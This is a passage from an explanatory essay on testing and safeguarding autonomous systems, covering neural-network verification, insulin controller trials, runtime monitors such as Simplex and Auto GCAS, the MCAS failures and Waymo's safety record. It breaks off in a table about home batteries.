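In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) tried to rule out such errors by proof. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we know which case applies to each unit, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, too many to check, so the program considers a unit's two cases separately only when it can't make progress otherwise. It searches for an input that violates a stated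 property. If it proves that there is none, the property holds for every input in the range searched, including those nobody simulated.

The program tested ten properties, with mixed results.

- With an intruder directly ahead, the networks should never answer "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. Two properties of this kind held in all 42 networks tested.
- With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay on the safe side of a fixed limit. This held in 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four.
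- In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated answer. This failed in 35 networks. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous instruction.
- One network should have continued a weak left turn or ended it when the vertical separation was large. The program found an input for which it did neither, and the developers planned to retrain it.

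The program in *Reluplex* used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It checked the rounding error but did not guarantee that the error could never affect a result.

These properties are also limited to one instruction at a time. An aircraft receives a new instruction every second, and a series of reasonable-looking instructions can still end in a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analyzed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each instruction, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Their method starts from every kind of near collision and works backward second by second, looking for an encounter that began at a safe distance.

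It usually found one within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into danger. A risk ratio can hide collisions that the system causes. If there would be 100 collisions without the system and 5 with it, the ratio is a low 0.05, even if the system caused all 5.

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in the original evaluation. Batches averaged about 17 near collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when the altitude gap was closing. In the second case, a tester who ran one batch would very probably have found no near collisions.

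They did prove that a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid was safe in a smaller operating envelope, with the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second under the same easy conditions. The networks were an early prototype and ACAS Xa uses a table, so these results don't show that airliners carry an unsafe system.

### A diabetes simulator in place of animal tests

People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin day and night, but too much can make them lose consciousness. A closed-loop controller reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes, including while the patient sleeps. Most of these controllers are designed by hand. Until 2008, developers had to test them on animals before trying them on people.

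That year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for the animal tests. It models how glucose from a meal passes through the stomach and gut into the blood and how insulin acts on it. According to a doctoral thesis by Visentin, the researchers fitted the glucose model to measurements from 204 healthy people. They then created 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children, by drawing values from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes. The simulator also includes sensor and pump errors, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*.

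The University of Virginia reported that the FDA approved human trials of the university's controller based on simulation alone, which cut development time from several years to six months. The simulator replaced animal testing, but developers still had to run the human trials.

Simulating a day of diabetes treatment takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, which also warns that good results in a simulator do not guarantee good results in people. Developers can use a simulator to rule out bad designs and to test situations that would be dangerous for a patient. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives three examples: lost sensor data, large calibration errors and meals the patient forgot to announce.

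A simulator can't reveal a danger that its equations leave out. In the 2008 and 2013 versions of the diabetes simulator, a meal had the same effect at breakfast as at dinner. Real patients respond differently to insulin over the day, and their glucose often rises in the early morning. The 2017 version added both effects, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Exercise, which can lower glucose sharply, was still missing when *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* appeared in 2022. A controller could therefore pass every simulated test and still give too much insulin before a run. Adding virtual patients wouldn't help, because they would all share the same equations.

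### Deciding without acting

In silent running, also known as shadow mode, a system receives live data and makes decisions, which are logged but not carried out. Developers learn whether the data arrive on time, whether the system decides within its time limit, how often it would act, and how often it disagrees with the people in charge. For example, a system that performed well on tidy old records may turn out to depend on a laboratory result that usually arrives an hour late.

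Silent running can't show whether the system's actions would help. If a silent system and the doctors agree on 900 of 1,000 decisions, the system would have changed patients' care in the other 100, but the log contains only the results of what the doctors did. Analysts can apply off-policy evaluation to the log, but that method needs overlap, meaning cases where doctors took the action the system would choose for similar patients. Silent running adds no overlap because it doesn't change what the doctors do.

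Automatic braking shows why silent running is better at finding false alarms than at measuring benefit. If a silent system would have braked and the car drove on safely, braking was probably unnecessary, unless the driver reacted. If the car crashed, engineers need a simulation to estimate whether braking would have prevented the crash.

When a system makes a series of decisions, the test also never puts it in the situations that its own earlier actions would create, although it would face them in use. For example, a system that would have given less fluid at noon makes its four o'clock decision about a patient who received more. Zhao makes a similar point about moving a rule to a new hospital, where the rule may seem to work at first but then lead patients into states for which it has little data.

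Silent running can measure an alarm's accuracy but not how doctors will respond to it. Heather Giannini and colleagues developed a machine-learned sepsis alarm at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and ran it silently before switching the alerts on. Gao and colleagues cite its specificity of 98% and sensitivity of 26%, meaning that it rarely raised a false alarm but missed about three-quarters of cases. Once the alerts were on, doctors ordered slightly more blood tests and fluids, but mortality did not differ significantly. This comparison was between two periods rather than between randomly assigned groups of patients.

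### Randomized trials of insulin controllers

Sue Brown and colleagues published a six-month trial of Control-IQ, a closed-loop insulin controller, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. Control-IQ is hand-designed and grew out of the Virginia research. It adjusted insulin by itself, but users had to announce their meals. The researchers randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or over, 112 to Control-IQ and 56 to a glucose sensor and a pump without closed-loop control.

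The main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It rose from 61% to 71% with the controller and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person using the controller developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous effect of too little insulin, after the tubing that delivers insulin failed.

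Participants knew which treatment they were getting, so some may have changed how they ate or dosed. But random assignment makes confounding much less of a concern than in the vasopressin study.

In 2025, Yogish Kudva and colleagues reported a 13-week trial of a later version in 319 adults with type 2 diabetes. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with the controller and from 51% to 52% without it. The trial extended the evidence to a much larger group of patients, but the system it tested was not fully automatic.

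Fully automatic controllers, which don't require users to enter meals, have a harder task because injected insulin takes effect more slowly than many meals raise glucose. In a 2023 trial by Charlotte Boughton and colleagues, 26 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes used such a controller and their usual type of pump for eight weeks each, in random order. Their glucose was in range 50% of the time with the controller and 36% with the pump. The 50% is not directly comparable with Control-IQ's 71% because Boughton's team chose people whose glucose was hard to control.

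Evidence for learned controllers is more limited. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce a hand-designed controller, much as the ACAS Xu networks reproduced a table. In a randomized crossover trial published in 2024, 15 adults used each controller for about 20 hours. They spent 86% of the time in range with the network and 87% with the original, and the network needed about a sixth of the computing. The similar results are encouraging, but 20 hours under supervision provide little evidence of how the network would perform on unusual days.

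A 2026 study, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, combined deep reinforcement learning with conventional control and a limit on doses. It tested the controller on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children in Simglucose, a free copy of the Virginia and Padova simulator. Simglucose reproduces the 2008 version, in which the time of day makes no difference, so training in it does not teach a controller to take particular care in the early morning.

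### When slower treatment did better

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and treats a dangerously fast one with rapid pacing or a shock. Patients can faint within seconds, so nobody has time to approve the treatment. The device follows programmed rules, and its main settings are how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before treatment starts.

In MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues tested the natural assumption that treatment should start early. They randomly assigned one of three settings to 1,500 patients who were at risk of a dangerous rhythm but had not yet had one, and followed them for 1.4 years on average. Treatment counted as inappropriate if the fast rhythm started outside the heart's lower chambers.

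| Setting | Heart rate and delay before treatment | Inappropriate treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199 beats per minute: 2.5 s; 200 or more: 1 s | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | 200 or more: 2.5 s | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 170–199: 60 s; 200–249: 12 s; 250 or more: 2.5 s | 5% | 4.9% |

The risk of death with the high-rate setting was 0.45 times that with the conventional one (95% interval 0.24 to 0.85). The ratio for the delayed setting was 0.56, but its interval (0.30 to 1.02) narrowly includes no difference. Only 74 people died in the trial, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Fainting was not significantly more common with either new setting.

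Even treatment that doctors had counted as appropriate was largely unnecessary. With the conventional setting, 22% of patients received it, compared with 9% with the high-rate setting and 6% with the delayed one. Since mortality did not rise with the high-rate or delayed setting, many of those rhythms must have been ones that would stop by themselves.

Records from conventional devices lack overlap and could not have shown this, because a device that always treats after 2.5 seconds leaves no examples of what an untreated rhythm does over the next minute. The trial is a reason not to assume that a system with little time to act should act as early as it can. Like ACAS X, a defibrillator can do better by waiting when there is time to learn whether action is needed.

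### How much use it takes to rule out a rare failure

Trials can measure common outcomes but say little about rare failures. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each use, and uses are independent. The probability of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

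(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million uses without a failure. One failure in n uses raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

In the Control-IQ trial, none of the 112 people using the controller had severe low blood sugar. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/112, or 2.7% of users in six months. If a million people used the controller, the trial result would be compatible with up to about 27,000 of them having severe low blood sugar every six months.

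The formula assumes that the uses are independent and that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Three million uses are weaker evidence than the formula implies if they come from the same few people on quiet days, or if a single cause, such as a power cut, could make many systems fail together.

### Waymo's crash record

Few learned systems have as long a record of acting alone as Waymo's cars. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025.

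The researchers compared Waymo's cars with human-driven vehicles in the same areas, using police crash reports and estimates of miles driven for the human-driven vehicles. They left out freeways, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and counted every crash, whoever caused it. Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. They had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths, but the 95% interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were only two such crashes when about 13 would have been expected.

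Critics object that the researchers work for Waymo, although the company publishes the crash data so that others can check the calculations. Another objection is that the human figures for injury crashes include a correction for those never reported to the police, about 32% of the total. Without it, an 80% reduction would shrink to about 71%, which is still large. A more serious objection is that the human average includes drunk or tired drivers and cars without automatic brakes, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car is probably smaller. The right comparison depends on whose trips the Waymo cars replace.

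The record also reflects the performance of the whole service, including its remote workers. Crash rates leave out other harms, such as the ambulance delays during the San Francisco power cut.

Deaths are much harder to assess. The United States had about 1.26 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2023. Driving 56.7 million miles without a fatal crash would give an upper bound of 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about four times the national rate. Showing a rate below 1.26 would take about 238 million miles, even with no fatal crashes.

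The record includes a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Counting that crash raises the bound to 8.4. Blaming the Waymo seems unfair, but leaving the crash out would mean judging fault for Waymo's cars and not for the human drivers in the comparison.

Waymo has since reported on its website that its cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. More miles make the estimate for serious injuries more precise, but the total combines results from several versions of the software. The pooled figure is a good guide to the current version only if the updates did not make the software less safe.

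### Monitoring for drift and testing again

A system can perform worse without any change to its software, because patients, equipment and habits change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a machine-learning sepsis alarm after COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients so much that the alarm kept sounding needlessly.

Zhao recommends monitoring outcomes overall and in subgroups, how often the system takes each action, its uncertainty, human overrides and the quality of incoming data. A material change should lead to a review, a return to the earlier version or a new prospective test. Gao and colleagues likewise regard monitoring after deployment as a condition of safe use.

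Outcomes matter most but reveal problems slowly. If mortality rises from 10% to 12%, a hospital needs about 1,470 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the share of patients given a drug rises from 30% to 40%, about 140 patients are enough. The change in drug use may be harmless, or even correct if patients have become sicker, but it gives the hospital something specific to investigate while there is still time to prevent deaths.

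Outcomes can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Leaving a small, randomly chosen share of cases to the older rule is one way to keep measuring the system's effect. This is easiest to justify while people still doubt which rule is better, and hard to justify for something like an airbag.

The aircraft collision-avoidance systems TCAS and ACAS X are designed to be monitored in use. Each time either system instructs a pilot to climb or descend, it also broadcasts the instruction and details of the other aircraft. Researchers, airlines and regulators collect these reports. Katz and colleagues describe how the reports showed where TCAS clashed with normal traffic patterns, and how the developers of ACAS X used them to greatly reduce unwanted alerts.

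Developers have to repeat some of the testing after an update. Installing a new rule in ACAS X means uploading a new table, but the developers had to rerun their simulations after each change, and tuning took 15 months. Retraining a learned system to fix one mistake can change unrelated decisions. Developers can replay old encounters and every known failure through the new version, though this mostly catches problems they have seen before. Whether an update also needs official approval depends on the law.

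Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin shows how hard it can be to confirm a fix. In late 2025 the city's school district reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. According to the district, at least five came after an update that Waymo had said would solve the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December to change the software again. In January 2026, with the recall already issued, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote worker wrongly said the bus's signals were off. Testing the driving software alone would not have caught the worker's mistake.

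## Limits enforced while the system runs

Testing can't rule out every rare failure, and a learned system needs new tests each time its developers retrain it. Engineers therefore often add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each action as the system runs and can block or replace it. The monitor can be much simpler than the system it checks, because it only has to recognize an action that would make an accident unavoidable, not find the best action.

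### The Simplex design

Lui Sha described the best-known arrangement, called Simplex, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's group, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The design pairs a capable but unproven controller, such as a neural network, with a simpler one that engineers trust. A runtime monitor makes repeated checks and switches between the two controllers.

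1. It reads the system's current state and the action that the unproven controller proposes.
2. It calculates what state that action would lead to by the next check.
3. It works out whether the trusted controller could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If so, it lets the action through. If not, it hands control to the trusted controller.

The recoverable set contains every state from which the trusted controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. A system can be within those limits now and still be outside the set. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no brakes could stop in time.

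Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 m/s and the trusted controller needs 300 m of height to pull out. Engineers add a buffer of 50 m for errors in the measured height. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, during which the aircraft loses another 10 m. It must therefore switch by the time the aircraft is this far above the ground:

300 + 50 + 100 × 0.1 = 360 m

At 360 m, the aircraft is 3.6 seconds from impact. If the monitor found the aircraft at 355 m and waited for the next check, the pull-out would start at 345 m and use up part of the buffer. A pilot who took two seconds to react to a warning at 360 m would start the pull-out at 160 m, far too low.

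The 360 m figure applies only to this rate of descent. In a steeper dive, the aircraft needs more height to pull out and falls further between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the last part of the margin, which is to multiply the fastest possible rate of change by the time between checks.

Engineers can work out the recoverable set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the recovery at every check. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the first approach needs little computing in flight, but it becomes very hard for complex systems and often yields a set that is smaller than necessary. The second handles changing surroundings better, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

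If the recoverable set is too small, the monitor takes over from the capable but unproven controller when it doesn't need to. For example, if engineers could prove only that the aircraft recovers from 600 m, the monitor would take over at 660 m, and the unproven controller could never fly lower. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these unnecessary takeovers by giving a mobile robot several trusted controllers and calculating the recoverable set for its current conditions. They report that the design stayed safe when they introduced faults and when the main controller was a learned one.

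Even the second controller doesn't have to be proven safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues have the monitor check each backup plan before relying on it. If the controller doesn't produce a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s flown by neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands.

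In all these versions, the guarantee does not depend on how the main controller works, so developers can retrain it without verifying the monitor again. But the guarantee covers only the limits that engineers wrote into the monitor, so a monitor that prevents crashes into the ground will not stop an aircraft from flying to the wrong airport.

### Shields, barriers, caps and refusals

A shield restricts a learned decision rule that chooses from a list of actions. Engineers model the possible situations and where each action can lead, then compute the situations from which the system can always continue safely. The shield removes any action that might lead outside those situations. Suppose a robot uses one unit of battery charge per step, or two uphill, and is four steps from its charger with 11 units left. One more step away could leave it with 9 units when it might need 10 to return, so the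 shield blocks that step. Developers also use shields during reinforcement learning so that a system can try actions without causing accidents.

Control barrier functions suit continuous actions such as braking. Engineers choose a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or more when the system is safe and negative when it is not. A filter then permits only actions that satisfy this condition:

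dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is how fast *h* changes under the action, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition lets the safety margin shrink quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the main controller's command.

The car in the earlier braking example travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 56.25 m to stop. For this car, *h* can be the distance to the obstacle minus 56.25 m. With α set to 1 per second, the filter works like this.

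| Distance to obstacle | *h* | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 43.75 m | Accelerating by up to 3.7 m/s² |
| 86.25 m | 30 m | Holding speed, but no acceleration |
| 71.25 m | 15 m | Braking at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 56.25 m | 0 | Full braking only |

A Simplex monitor would do nothing until about the last row and then brake as hard as possible. The barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently, but it requires more computation and leaves the main controller a little less freedom.

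A hard cap, the simplest of these limits, restricts a dose or a rate of change whatever the situation. One cap may not be enough, because a pump limited to 2 units every five minutes can still deliver 24 units in an hour. Such a pump also needs a cap on the total.

A system can also withhold a decision when its estimate is too uncertain. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 decisions would be wrong, and it withholds 100, including 40 of the wrong ones. The remaining 900 decisions contain 10 errors, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 1%. If nobody can take over the 100 withheld cases, their safety depends on the fallback action.

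The table shows what each limit depends on, using the same examples.

| Limit | What engineers must know in advance | If the model is wrong | If a sensor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | How much room recovery needs | If the pull-out takes 380 m, the aircraft hits the ground | If the measured height is 100 m too high, the switch comes too late |
| Shield | The possible situations and where each action can lead | If a step can take three units, the robot may run out of power | If the battery gauge reads high, the robot may go too far |
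| Barrier function | The equations of motion and the limits of the brakes | If a wet road halves the braking, the car at 86.25 m can no longer stop, but the filter lets it hold its speed | If the measured distance is 10 m too long, the car may hit the obstacle at up to 12.6 m/s |
| Hard cap | The largest amount that everyone in the operating envelope can tolerate | A cap meant for adults allows an overdose in a child | The cap still holds, but the system may needlessly dose up to it |
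| Refusal | How uncertainty relates to error in actual use, and a safe fallback action | The system may be confident and wrong | A stuck sensor may give steady, plausible readings that raise no doubt |

Engineers can protect the first three limits against known errors by designing for the worst case. A filter always set for a wet road would allow 112.5 m for the car to stop from 30 m/s. It would slow the car unnecessarily on dry roads, and its guarantee would still fail on ice.

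### How the F-16 avoids the ground

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which follows programmed rules, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

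Auto GCAS treats the pilot as the unproven controller. It uses navigation data, a terrain map and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now. When that path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It always uses this manoeuvre, which engineers could test thoroughly and pilots already knew from training.

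The developers ranked preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In 1995, to define interference, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided that an activation would not count as a nuisance if it came within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. In the earlier example, the last possible moment was at 300 m, and the monitor switched 0.6 seconds earlier, at 360 m. Switching at 500 m would have been two seconds early, and pilots would probably have found it intrusive.

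The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, start it manually, choose smaller buffers for low flying or turn the system off. The override carries a risk, since a disoriented pilot might interrupt a correct recovery. But without it, the system could force an aircraft into a manoeuvre that the pilot knows is wrong. The system also protects pilots only if they leave it on. In a study that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

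Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. That count appears to date from about 2019, so the total may have risen. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organizations helped develop the system and may not be impartial, but some of the saves are hard to dispute because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has almost no other way to survive.

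AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Confirming that figure would require a count of equipped aircraft that crashed anyway, as well as a count of saves. Some crashes also happen in conditions where the system can't operate. In one crash in South Korea, a partial electrical failure began 11 seconds after takeoff and soon disabled both the inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Auto GCAS is designed to stay off when a system it relies on has failed. This prevents it from pulling the aircraft in the wrong direction, but it also leaves pilots without its protection when their instruments may be failing too.

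### Insulin caps and automatic suspension

An insulin pump's main fallback is to stop delivery, but insulin already delivered keeps lowering glucose for hours. Suppose one unit eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the patient is at 180 with three units still active. Without food, glucose would fall to about 30, which is dangerously low, even if the pump stopped at once. With two units active, it would fall to 80, which is safe. A cap on active insulin therefore keeps the patient in the recoverable set, where stopping delivery can still prevent dangerously low glucose.

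Suspension also has to start early. Basal-IQ, a rule-based system for Tandem's insulin pumps, stops insulin delivery if it predicts that glucose will be below 80 mg/dL in 30 minutes. If glucose is 120 mg/dL and falling by 1.5 mg/dL a minute, the prediction is 75, so the pump stops delivering insulin while the patient's glucose is still normal. Delivery resumes when glucose starts to rise.

Control-IQ, the hand-designed controller from the randomized trials, can also give extra doses by itself, at most one an hour and no more than 6 units each. These limits matter most when the glucose sensor reads too high, because the controller then gives insulin the patient doesn't need. They limit how much harm the fault can do in an hour, but they don't detect it. A sensor can also read too low, for instance when a sleeping patient lies on it, and the pump then stops unnecessarily.

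Going too long without insulin can cause ketoacidosis, so suspension needs a limit as well. Basal-IQ stops delivery for at most two hours in any two-and-a-half-hour period. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, another hand-designed controller, leaves its automatic mode after four hours of delivering insulin at its maximum rate. Glucose that stays high despite so much insulin may mean that the sensor is wrong or the tubing is blocked, and the patient has to find out which.

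### MCAS: one sensor and too much authority

The rule-based MCAS function on the Boeing 737 MAX could also act against the pilot, but it lacked several of Auto GCAS's safeguards. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle acceptably at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

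MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any one flight. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the sensor it used read about 21° higher than the other. The aircraft had the information to detect the fault, but MCAS did not compare the two readings.

MCAS also had no limit on how often it could act. One activation moved the tail by up to 2.5° over about ten seconds, which Boeing had raised from 0.6° in an early version. The tail could move just under 5° in that direction, so two uncorrected activations could take it to its limit. If the pilots moved it back with their electric trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and activated again, and it kept doing this for as long as the sensor reading stayed high. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times.

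Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX relied on the pilots to contain a malfunction. According to the US House committee that investigated the plane's two crashes, Boeing assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

The off switch didn't reliably solve the problem either, because an override is useful only if people can still control the system after they use it. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing the same type of failure switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, as the first Lion Air crew had done successfully. But they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. The electric motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

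Boeing's redesign addressed all three faults. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5°. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. MCAS can stay off when they disagree because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A system that has to keep working needs at least three sensors, so that it can ignore a faulty one that disagrees with the other two.

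### When stopping is dangerous

An automated car that can't continue safely performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in its lane. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that stay in their lane by themselves, requires the car to ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least 10 seconds after the request, then puts on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 30 m/s would take 7.5 seconds and 112.5 m to stop. Gentle braking gives the traffic behind more time to react, but the car may still stop in a motorway lane.

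Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software, which was partly learned, misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. During the San Francisco power cut two years later, a Waymo car stayed where it was and delayed an ambulance. No single fallback action would have been right in both cases, so the car has to choose between stopping and pulling over when it may already have misjudged the situation.

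An aircraft in flight cannot stop. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers often use a safe circling path as the fallback for airplanes, but that only works until the fuel runs out. If the pilot can't fly, the aircraft eventually has to land itself. Garmin's Autoland, a rule-based system for small aircraft, chooses a suitable airport, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can engage automatically.

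On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Garmin's Autoland system engaged and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. Garmin called this the system's first use in an emergency (ABC News, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025). Early reports suggested that the pilots had been unable to fly, but the aircraft's operator said they remained conscious and capable (Aviation A2Z, *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated*, 2025). They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on (heise online, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*).

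The flight showed that Autoland can handle a whole emergency landing outside a test, but the pilots could probably have landed the aircraft themselves, so it isn't evidence that Autoland saved anyone. Their decision still seems sensible, because lack of oxygen can impair pilots' judgment before they notice it, and they could have taken back control if the system had made a mistake.

### Monitors for learned controllers

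Auto GCAS and insulin pumps check quantities with known limits, such as height and glucose. Engineers can't easily write down the recoverable set for a robot arm that follows instructions like "put the bowl on the plate". Some of these arms run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their monitors check for indirect signs of trouble, such as an arm that has stopped moving.

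A neural network can also learn a barrier function, but the learned function may be wrong, so the system needs a way to detect when it no longer holds. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested two monitors on systems whose barrier functions were valid, so every alarm was false. The highest alarm rates were 11.4% for one monitor and 3.5% for the other, both below the guaranteed maximum. This guarantee does not limit missed faults, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet it.

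In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in simulation. They let two vision-language-action models attempt a range of tasks and saved the simulation's state every few steps. From the saved points, they either let the model continue or first ran a short scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, let go of any object and drew back. They simulated 128,340 such continuations in total.

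One simple monitor raised an alarm when the robot arm had made no progress for too long. The researchers set its threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new runs with OpenVLA-OFT, its false alarm rate was 7.25% and it missed 12% of failures. With π0.5, the false alarm rate was 7.04%, but it missed 48% of failures. A learned monitor that used OpenVLA-OFT's internal signals had a false alarm rate of 26.5%, although its developers had also aimed for 5%. A threshold that works on one set of runs can therefore fail on another, which is also a problem for systems that refuse to act above a set level of uncertainty.

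Many alarms also came too late. Of 66 failed runs with OpenVLA-OFT, 34 included a moment when continuing or using the scripted recovery would have given at least an even chance of success. In half of those 34 runs, the last such moment came by step 64 of 220, but the monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average. In the other 32 runs, failure was more likely than success with either response, no matter when the alarm came.

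Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then asked whether it was worth stopping the arm and restarting the task after an alarm. They assumed that a restart costs ten times as much as a typical successful run. Their figures for OpenVLA-OFT give these results for 1,000 runs.

- About 137 runs fail, and the monitor catches 121 of them. Stopping each one early saves 87 steps on average, which adds up to about 11 restarts' worth of time.
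- The other 863 runs would succeed, but the monitor interrupts 63 of them. Each interruption costs about 1.24 restarts, including the new attempt, or 78 in total.

The monitor would break even only if it gave false alarms in no more than about 1% of successful runs. No monitor clearly beat doing nothing with either full-strength model. The learned monitor did better than doing nothing in three of six tests with a deliberately weakened model, which failed more often. False alarms did much less harm when they triggered the scripted recovery instead of a restart, but the monitors still showed no clear benefit with the full-strength models.

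These results depend heavily on the assumed losses. Every failure in the study was a task that ran out of time, and nothing broke. If a failure could damage equipment or injure someone, the same monitor would be worth using once each alarm on a failing run prevented harm equivalent to a little over half the loss from a restart. The alarm would have to sound before the harm occurred, though, and step 133 may be too late.

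## When many autonomous systems act at once

A runtime monitor usually has no information about how thousands of other systems will respond to the same signal. Most estimates of an intervention's effect also assume no interference, but one system's action can change the effect of another's. A benefit measured accurately in a system tested alone can therefore disappear when many copies run together.

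### Ten thousand home batteries

Suppose a home battery is programmed to charge at 5 kW when electricity costs €30 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and discharge at 5 kW when it costs €50. Each extra megawatt of demand raises the price by €0.20, and each extra megawatt of supply lowers it by the same amount. One battery changes the price by a tenth of a cent. If 10,000 batteries follow the same rule, they shift 50 MW at once and change the price by €10.

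| Batteries acting together | Power shifted | Price when charging | Price when discharging | Gain per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 MW | €30 | €50 | €20 |
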